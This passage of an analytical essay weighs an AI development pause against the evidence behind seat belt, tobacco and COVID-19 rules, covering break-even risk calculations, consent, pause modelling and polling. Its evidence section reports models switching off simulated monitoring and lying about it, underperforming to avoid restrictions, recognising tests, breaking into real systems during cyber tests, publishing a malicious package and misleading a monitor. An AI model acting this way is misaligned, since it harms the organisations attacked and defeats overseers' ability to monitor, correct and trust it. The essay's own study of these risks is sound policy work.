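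The calculation also assumes that the pause delays every benefit by exactly a year, does no other harm, and postpones a launch that would otherwise succeed. If the launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths from the delay would be a tenth lower, and the break-even point would fall from 0.75 to about 0.67.

A longer pause must lower the risk of extinction from AI by more to be justified. If AI would end all deaths, a 20-year pause would have to lower that risk by about 15 percentage points. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk at around 10%. At that figure, even removing the whole risk wouldn't justify a 20-year pause if only present lives counted. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the same pause would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points.

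Counting years of life instead of lives can strengthen the case for a pause. Many people who die in a given year are old, and better medicine might give them another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. On those figures, even if AI could postpone every death, a one-year pause would save more years of life than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. If AI could stop aging altogether, this advantage would disappear, because someone who died during the pause would lose as many centuries of life as someone killed by extinction.

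Gains in quality of life have the opposite effect. Suppose AI didn't lengthen lives but made them twice as good. Each person would lose one year of that improvement if AI were delayed by a year, while the average person would lose 40 years at double quality in an extinction, equivalent to 80 years at today's quality. To break even, the pause would need to cut the risk of extinction by 1/80, or 1.25 percentage points.

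Counting future people changes the break-even point the most. Ritchie and Mathieu report 132 million births in 2025, and at that rate another 8.3 billion people would be born in about 63 years. Counting them as well as people alive today would halve the break-even point, to about 0.37 points. Counting every later generation could bring it close to zero. Bostrom found in earlier work that if future people count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

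Some supporters of faster AI leave the distant future out of their calculations. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases the case for speed on the benefits to billions of people now alive, and argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. If AI would end all deaths, both choices minimize the expected number of deaths. The year's delay would save an expected 830 million lives, but 62 million people would die during it. The decade's delay would save an expected 83 million, but about 620 million would die.

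Barnett's doubt about distant forecasts is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to ignore the next generation. Nobody needs a forecast covering billions of years to know that if everyone died in 2030, no children would be born in 2040. None of these calculations shows how much a pause would lower the risk, which is their most important input.

### Who would gain most from speed?

The risk worth accepting differs greatly between people, which an average doesn't show. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's simple formula, a child with 70 years left should accept a risk of up to 22% that launching it kills everybody. An 85-year-old with six years left should accept up to 77%. Bostrom concludes that people who are ill, poor or unhappy should also accept more risk, because they have less to lose and many of them can't wait long.

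Many people think public policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for launching AI earlier. One could object that an 85-year-old has already had a full life, while a child who dies in an AI disaster has not. Bostrom replies that old age seems expendable mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

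That study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that a chance of extending their lives justifies risking the decades a child can already expect to live. COVID-19 restrictions burdened the young largely to protect the old. A long AI pause would do the reverse, because the old would be the most likely to die before any life-extending treatments arrived.

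Bostrom's claim about the poor depends on their receiving the new medicine. Effective drugs have often reached poor countries years after rich ones. If rejuvenation treatments arrived just as late, people in poor countries would share the risk of extinction from the start but wait much longer for the benefit. Bostrom mentions that the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but leaves such questions out of his analysis.

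### Has the patient agreed?

A surgeon normally gets the patient's consent before operating. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks may go too far.

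Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He calls it "a kind of paternalism" to reply that people are confused and would choose the gamble if they thought clearly. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes giving people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everybody.

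Launching superintelligence would force a gamble on people who would rather live out an ordinary life, though opponents of a pause can say that pausing denies the gamble to people who want to take it. The surgery analogy obscures this conflict, because a heart patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, whereas a decision to launch superintelligence would apply to all eight billion people.

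Bostrom has answered similar objections from other critics online. He said the patient presumably makes the final decision, and the analysis is meant to inform that choice, whoever makes it. He also said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. Häggström calls the same restriction in the paper "a kind of deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may still act on. Bostrom has accepted that people may quote the paper without its qualifications.

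People also care about more than how long and pleasant their own lives will be. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but only for people now alive. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might want an earlier one for his parents', and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Many people also want humanity to continue after them, and no one has a similarly strong opposite wish to cancel that out. Bostrom agrees that such preferences exist, but says they belong in a separate analysis of extinction risk that he hasn't done.

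Average life expectancy also leaves out how people die. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can stand for the share of people a launch would kill. Read that way, launching is the better choice in the simple model even if it is certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, as long as the others live another 1,400 years on average. Almost everyone would find such a launch monstrous. Bostrom has replied to a critic that killing people by lottery may be wrong even if the average is the same, and that the model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. That is a fair defense of the model, but it also means that a longer average life isn't enough to justify a launch.

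### Could medical AI be exempt?

A government could reduce the harm from a pause by exempting specialized systems, such as programs that read scans or predict the shapes of proteins. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would require no approval for training runs below 10^22 operations and would allow monitored runs up to 10^24. Its research limits would target work that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce, so work on many medical tools could continue. The summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't mention an exemption for medicine, though Congress could add one.

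Barnett doubts that specialized tools would be enough. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He adds that the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous.

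This is a good reason to think that a pause would sacrifice some benefits even with an exemption. An exemption could still do a lot of good, since a tool that finds tumors earlier can save lives without transforming the economy. The harder problem would be deciding what to exempt, because a model that designs proteins for medicines might also help someone design a toxin. Regulators would have to look at what a system can do as well as what its maker sells it for.

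Medical progress would also reduce the number of deaths from waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. If exempt systems could save half the lives that advanced AI would have saved, a one-year pause would lead to half as many deaths, and the highest break-even point in the table would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.37.

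## Is the evidence for an AI pause as clear as the evidence behind health laws?

Health officials need evidence that something is dangerous and separate evidence that a proposed remedy reduces the danger. Seat belt laws had both, because crash records showed the danger and Britain's trial measured the law's effect on it. For generational tobacco bans, there is still evidence only of the danger. The evidence that advanced AI could be dangerous grew considerably in 2026. There is much less evidence about what a pause would do, because nobody has tried one.

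### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the danger. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It recommends no particular policy.

The evidence is good for some harms. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and hackers linked to governments use it in their attacks. The evidence is much weaker for loss of control, the danger behind many calls for a pause. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult.

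AI systems could cause loss of control only if they were able to undermine human control, tended to do so, and had access to something important, such as cloud computing or a power grid. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of these abilities but concluded that current systems could not cause loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal at all costs switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Other models did worse on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

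These findings make other safety tests less reliable too. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and one that behaves differently in tests could pass a safety check and still be dangerous in use. Smoking researchers didn't have this problem, because tobacco smoke is the same whether or not anyone is studying it. They also had more time. Doll and his colleagues followed British doctors for 50 years, while AI companies replace their best models every few months.

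Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt rules that are useless or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a similar warning from a United Nations panel that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the second, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent groups would.

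The dilemma doesn't favor either side. It describes what can go wrong with acting and with waiting, but not how likely each mistake is.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, and some of their reassurance is already out of date. They described AI agents that reliably failed at long tasks, but in 2026, Anthropic models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time during cybersecurity tests and broke into real organisations' computers.

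Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

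In July Anthropic called the incidents it then knew about closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It later changed its mind. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, adding stronger hints that the targets were real, but its behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

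The company's safeguards also performed poorly. Its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious. When it later tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

The assessment is good evidence that capable models can do serious damage their developers neither intended nor foresaw, but weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. The models were doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, each worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently.

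Other companies have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI's agents also hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and built their own message board, so at least some of the failures involved models working together.

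In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also interpreted a statement by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as a sign that Astra was misaligned, meaning it acted against its intended goals. In early September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. This shows that a company can find problems serious enough to delay a launch, but it doesn't show how much harm the model would have done or that every company would have waited.

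In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources at or close to the two companies. The article's opening sentence, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), refers to "many employees" but gives no number. These employees may have seen systems that outsiders have not, so their fears deserve some weight. But people willing to talk to a reporter are not a random sample of staff. A model can also be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals, even if it could never escape human control.

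### How this compares with the evidence on smoking

The table sets the evidence of loss of control beside what the Surgeon General's committee had on lung cancer in 1964.

| Evidence | Smoking, 1964 | Loss of control of AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of the feared outcome | 1,833 lung cancer deaths among smokers in seven studies | None |
| Comparison group | Non-smokers | None for catastrophe, though researchers can compare models' behavior |
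| Measure of exposure | Cigarettes a day | No agreed measure |
| Lesser warning signs | Chronic bronchitis | Deception in tests, break-ins to real systems |

Nobody can calculate a death rate from the AI incidents, or even a reliable failure rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs, across the four incidents, in which a model attacked real systems. Dividing seven by 481 million would be misleading, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

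AI researchers do have one advantage over Doll and Hill, who could not rerun a patient's life without cigarettes. Anthropic could rerun a model from the same moment with a single detail changed. Such experiments can show what causes a particular behavior, but not whether that behavior would ever lead to a catastrophe.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes borrowing the smoking researchers' methods more directly. Hospitals, banks and similar institutions would record AI recommendations in a standard format, along with scores for how well each one fits the evidence and the institution's policies, and whether a human expert overrode the recommendation. Researchers could then check whether low scores are associated with bad outcomes. Nobody has collected the outcomes yet, and another AI model would do the scoring. The method would suit common mistakes, such as bad medical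 advice, but researchers could not work out the chance of human extinction by counting those mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider predictions, simulations and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, as well as harms that have already happened. That is sensible for a technology this new, but a prediction's reliability depends on its assumptions, and experts disagree widely about those.

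Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The largest survey, in late 2023, had responses from 2,778 published researchers, though most of those invited didn't reply. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Gan also cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. Another group, the AI Futures Project, uses 75% in its example of very fast, unregulated development. These figures are answers to different questions, so they aren't directly comparable.

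The researchers' median estimates are high enough to justify taking the danger seriously. An airline would ground a plane that its engineers thought had a 5% chance of crashing. But the estimates are a poor basis for precise calculations, because no AI researcher has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction, whereas engineers have seen planes crash and know what to look for.

### When companies announce the danger themselves

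Tobacco companies denied that their products were dangerous, while AI companies often say theirs are. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. A similar admission would have been against a tobacco company's interests, but this warning might be good publicity for AI companies because it makes their products seem powerful.

Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) is suspicious of AI executives' warnings. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares them with cigarette executives, who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future threats, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control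 what they have built. Some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them stopped work. That September, the President of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

This sequence could reflect a strategy, but it could also be that executives believed the warnings and kept building because their rivals did. Internal documents eventually showed what tobacco companies had known. Kayser-Bril cites nothing similar from AI companies and thinks a secret agreement is less likely than opportunism. Kayser-Bril was writing in April 2026, before the summer's disclosures, and claimed that the warnings relied more on films than on facts.

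The opposing view is that the warnings are sincere and that some come from people with little to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In a related article, Fortune (2026) quotes another insider, Marks, who said that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to continue. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio took the danger seriously but criticized the companies, saying they admit to catastrophic risks without offering convincing technical solutions.

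Companies now have reasons to play down the danger too. Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to attract investors while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Even if Kayser-Bril is right about executives' motives for talking about extinction, the danger could still be real. It makes more sense to judge the companies by evidence that outsiders can check, such as the Mythos 5 transcript Anthropic published. But as with tobacco, the companies hold most of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that the companies also have more capable systems than they let the public use.

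### What would a pause achieve?

The nearest thing to a trial of an AI pause came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own tests to add monitoring and safeguards. Those pauses were brief and voluntary, and development continued. Anyone estimating the effect of a pause in development therefore has to rely on modeling.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built one of the more detailed models of an AI pause. In it, an AI developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its systems more capable, and doing safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system by the same proportion. A powerful system poses a danger every month it runs, and each step to a stronger, untested system adds more danger, however slowly the developer takes it. A pause prevents new steps but leaves existing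 systems running.

If development resumes exactly where it left off, a short pause reduces the overall danger when

m × A > w,

where m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still to come, and w is the danger of running the current system for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only prolongs exposure to the current system.

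Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's example. In it, unregulated development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that time. Each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of the danger from later systems. On the formula's scale, where a 75% chance counts as 1.386, a one-month pause at the start has a benefit of about 0.119 and a downside of about 0.002.

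The 8.3% comes from a guess rather than a measurement. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk by that much. The model therefore can't be evidence that a pause works, because it assumes the benefit. It is useful for testing how much its results depend on its assumptions.

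The next table applies Gan's formula to other values. Each figure is the risk of catastrophe after a one-year pause at the start, during which computing power stays constant and the usual safety research continues.

| Productivity of safety research | If the risk was 75% | If it was 10% | If it was 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 40% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| A quarter of that | 67% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
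| A tenth of that | 72% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| Zero | 76% | 10.2% | 5.1% |

By the earlier calculation, a one-year pause must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to break even if AI would otherwise end all deaths. Starting from a 5% risk, the pause meets this threshold if safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, but not if it is a tenth as productive. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about a pause because they expect different amounts of progress from safety research.

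Gan mainly asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a foreign rival doesn't catch up. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the combined ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together 17.2 months. The developer would have 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30), no policy could keep both promises.

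Under Gan's suggested policy, the developer does only safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to develop new systems at the original pace, and can use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and would get no service until development finished in month 30.

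These results assume that developers obey the rules, that someone can measure the danger each month, and that safety methods learned on weaker systems still work on stronger ones. The analysis includes rivals only as a deadline. Gan says the figures illustrate one set of judgments and are not estimates.

### Could a pause make things worse?

Some opponents think a pause would increase the danger, much as critics of seat belt laws warned that belted drivers would take more risks. Researchers could check that warning against casualty records, but they can't check the claim about a pause in a similar way because the pause hasn't happened.

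Critics of a pause worry that safety research would stall. Researchers learn by trying methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them with old systems. Critics point out that before large language models existed, safety research was mostly theoretical and produced little of use.

A pause today would give safety researchers far better systems to study than their predecessors had. Anthropic's investigation learned a lot from existing models but didn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so there is plenty left to learn. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development and half of early knowledge goes out of date. In that case, the best 12-month pause starts in the tenth month and cuts the risk from 75% to 27%, but an immediate pause still cuts it to 30%. The worry that early safety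 research is less useful is therefore a better argument for a later pause than for no pause.

Opponents also warn of an overhang, meaning computing power that builds up during a pause. If chips kept improving at the pace of the 2010s, they would be about 16 times as powerful for the same price after ten years. Developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, leaving little time to notice and fix problems. Supporters reply that a government could also restrict chips and lift the pause gradually, though a gradual end requires political discipline that may not last.

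In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, provided computing power keeps growing, because the developer then passes through the most dangerous stages faster. But this assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which the opponents dispute. If they are right, the pause could lower the risk by less, or raise it.

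The most serious worry is that development would move to countries or secret laboratories that care less about safety. An international agreement with inspections could prevent much of this, but no such agreement exists. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is only four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, one country could pause briefly on its own without losing its lead. A long pause would let the rival catch up, so it would make sense only if the leader thought the rival's systems would be just as safe as its own.

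### Does there have to be a disaster first?

Supporters of a pause often reply that demanding proof makes no sense here. Governments could wait for evidence about seat belts and smoking because those harms happen repeatedly. Many people died in the meantime, but their deaths supplied evidence that survivors could use. If the first AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to act on the evidence.

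This is a good answer to anyone who insists on seeing the catastrophe itself, but supporters still need to provide other evidence. Smaller failures can come first and happen many times, as the break-ins of 2026 did, and researchers can study those. The argument is strongest if AI could go from harmless to uncontrollable with little warning, but experts disagree about whether it could.

Opponents can answer that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost anything. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it. If the mere possibility of an irreversible disaster were enough to justify a restriction, the experiment would have had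 to be stopped regardless of this evidence.

A workable rule has to require supporters of a restriction to explain how the disaster would happen and point to parts of the process that researchers have already observed. The fear of losing control of AI partly meets this test. Researchers have seen models deceive people, recognise tests and break into real systems, but they have not seen a model hold out for long against determined efforts to shut it down. There is also no natural evidence that AI is safe, whereas physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had long caused collisions like those in particle colliders without disaster.

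Supporters of a pause should also say what evidence would change their minds. They might accept repeated independent tests showing that models behave the same way whether or not they recognize that they are being tested, or reliable methods for reading a model's internal workings. If they treat failures as proof that AI is dangerous and good behavior as proof only that models are hiding something, no evidence could end the pause.

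Governments need to examine the risks of a pause as closely as the risks of AI. Some opponents fear that enforcing a worldwide pause would require an authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. A rule against anything that might have an irreversible outcome would therefore forbid both developing superintelligence and pausing it. Governments have to compare how likely the two outcomes are, even if the estimates are rough.

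Hill also thought that heavier burdens need stronger evidence. The incidents of 2026 already justify requiring companies to report such failures and let outsiders test their models, since neither rule would burden companies much even if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. A short pause would need better evidence that researchers could use the time well, and a pause lasting decades would need much more.

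## Have the people an AI pause would bind agreed to it?

People can agree to a restriction in several ways, and some count for more than others. Someone who tells a pollster they like an idea hasn't committed to anything. A legislature can bind everyone, including people who voted against its members, but the members have to stand for re-election. In a referendum, people vote on the measure itself, though the losing side still has to obey. Individual consent is the strictest kind because each person can refuse.

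None of the health measures had the consent of everyone they covered. Legislatures passed most of them, officials issued most American COVID-19 orders under emergency powers, and referendums decided fluoridation in many cities and ended Massachusetts's first seat belt law. An AI pause without individual consent would therefore not be unusual. But Congress has not enacted a pause and Americans have never voted on one in a referendum, so its supporters can cite only polls as evidence of public support.

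### Slower, paused or banned?

Poll answers depend heavily on whether pollsters ask about slowing AI, pausing it or banning it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers only how fast AI is advancing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. That poll's main question is also only about speed.

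Most polls on pausing or banning AI come from organisations with a position on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 letter against superintelligence, was behind Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, made voters choose one policy from each pair. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes the survey, and the results below come from its *The AI Safety Majority*.

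| Pollster | Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two thirds in favor |
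| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favor, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

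The share of people who think AI is moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February, even though companies disclosed their models' break-ins between those months. The two questions weren't identical (16% of Pew's respondents were unsure), which could hide a small change. People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

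Support for a pause is about as high, but the questions made it easy to say yes. Bryson Gillette's respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. Nearly three quarters favored slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds favored an immediate pause, so more than a third must have favored both. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation.

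Another question in the same survey separates a pause from a ban more clearly. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as far exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop it. About 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Most Americans therefore rejected the way companies are developing it now, but fewer than a third wanted a permanent ban.

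Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban together, so its 68% support figure doesn't measure support for either one alone. Respondents also judged the bill from a description, since Sanders and Casar did not publish its text until two weeks later. Still, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were in favor.

Support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's polling depended heavily on the alternative. Only 21% of voters chose a ban over safety standards, while 63% chose a temporary ban over having no rules. Making the ban temporary may have helped, but the alternatives probably explain most of the difference. Both supporters and opponents of a pause can fairly cite these results, since most voters preferred a pause to doing nothing but preferred standards to a ban. The Sanders and Casar bill falls between these choices, because its pause would last until a new federal department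 had written the standards.

### When the question mentions innovation or China

Most people still favor caution when a question mentions innovation. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public first and 19% chose promoting innovation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found a smaller majority in August, with 59% for strict regulation and 25% for minimal regulation to promote innovation. However, losing some innovation is a vague loss, and neither question mentioned a concrete one such as a delayed cancer drug or a smaller pension.

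In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build AI that matches human experts. Fewer people endorsed the larger promise behind Bostrom's surgery analogy. Only 58% thought that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. The survey did not ask how many deaths from delay people would accept for a given reduction in the risk of extinction, which a government would have to decide.

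Some people's support for a pause may depend on whether China joins it. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred to advance quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. But careful development could mean much less than a pause. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 66% of Americans wanted policies to limit rapid AI development, and 43% agreed that China's Communist Party leading the world in AI would be a greater danger than rapid development at home. So at least 9% must have held both views, and those people might well oppose a pause that China didn't join.

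Getting China to join would require an agreement, and Americans are divided about that too. In the May poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. A long pause would depend on cooperation that about half of voters don't want, so it is probably less popular than the headline figures indicate.

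### More rules from a government few people trust

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more but doubt that it will do so effectively. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that in March 74% of adults thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Yet in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Slightly fewer, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

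Some of this distrust is probably aimed at whoever is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, when a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share lacking confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. But a change of president might not be enough to restore trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI, more than chose either party.

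Distrust of government could lead people to support a pause or oppose one. A simple prohibition leaves officials less room for favoritism than a licensing system, so voters who distrust officials might prefer it. But the Sanders and Casar bill would let a new federal department decide when the pause ends and handle licensing afterwards, so supporting it means trusting an agency that doesn't exist yet. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a group that campaigns for regulation, reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, but no single state could pause AI development across the country.

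### Popular support and no law

Seat belt laws only partly fit the pattern of passing against public opinion and becoming popular afterwards. Most Americans opposed compulsory belts in 1984, but most New York drivers favored their state's law before it took effect, and many of the later laws probably followed public opinion. The laws are therefore only a partial contrast to an AI pause, which seems to be popular already but unable to pass.

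The second half is true so far, but the bill is only a few months old. British campaigners tried and failed for most of the 1970s to get a seat belt law through Parliament, so a few months without a vote shows little about whether a pause can pass.

American seat belt laws also had car makers lobbying for them, an advantage that a pause lacks. Some AI executives have called for a slowdown, but Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the 2026 midterm elections, with little effect. President Trump's opposition is a larger obstacle because he could veto any bill. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that he resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

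The president's opponents have been cautious too. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding Sanders's proposal while taking a hard line on data centers. Politicians may fear losing donors, but they also try to judge which opinions will decide votes. Motorcycle helmet laws had majority support too, but few supporters chose candidates based on the issue, and polls on an AI pause don't show how many people would.

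### Would support last once people felt the costs?

No one has yet lived under an AI pause, so there is no equivalent of the surveys of New York drivers or Irish smokers. Support for health restrictions usually rose after they took effect, but mostly where the burden turned out to be small. The COVID-19 restrictions were a heavier burden.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who knew more about what AI can already do were more worried. Among the best informed, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the least informed. This suggests that support for restrictions doesn't depend on ignorance. But 39% of people who used AI every day supported unrestricted development, which put them among the groups most in favor of it. If using AI makes people value it more, support for restrictions could fall as daily use spreads, though it may instead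 be that enthusiasts use AI more.

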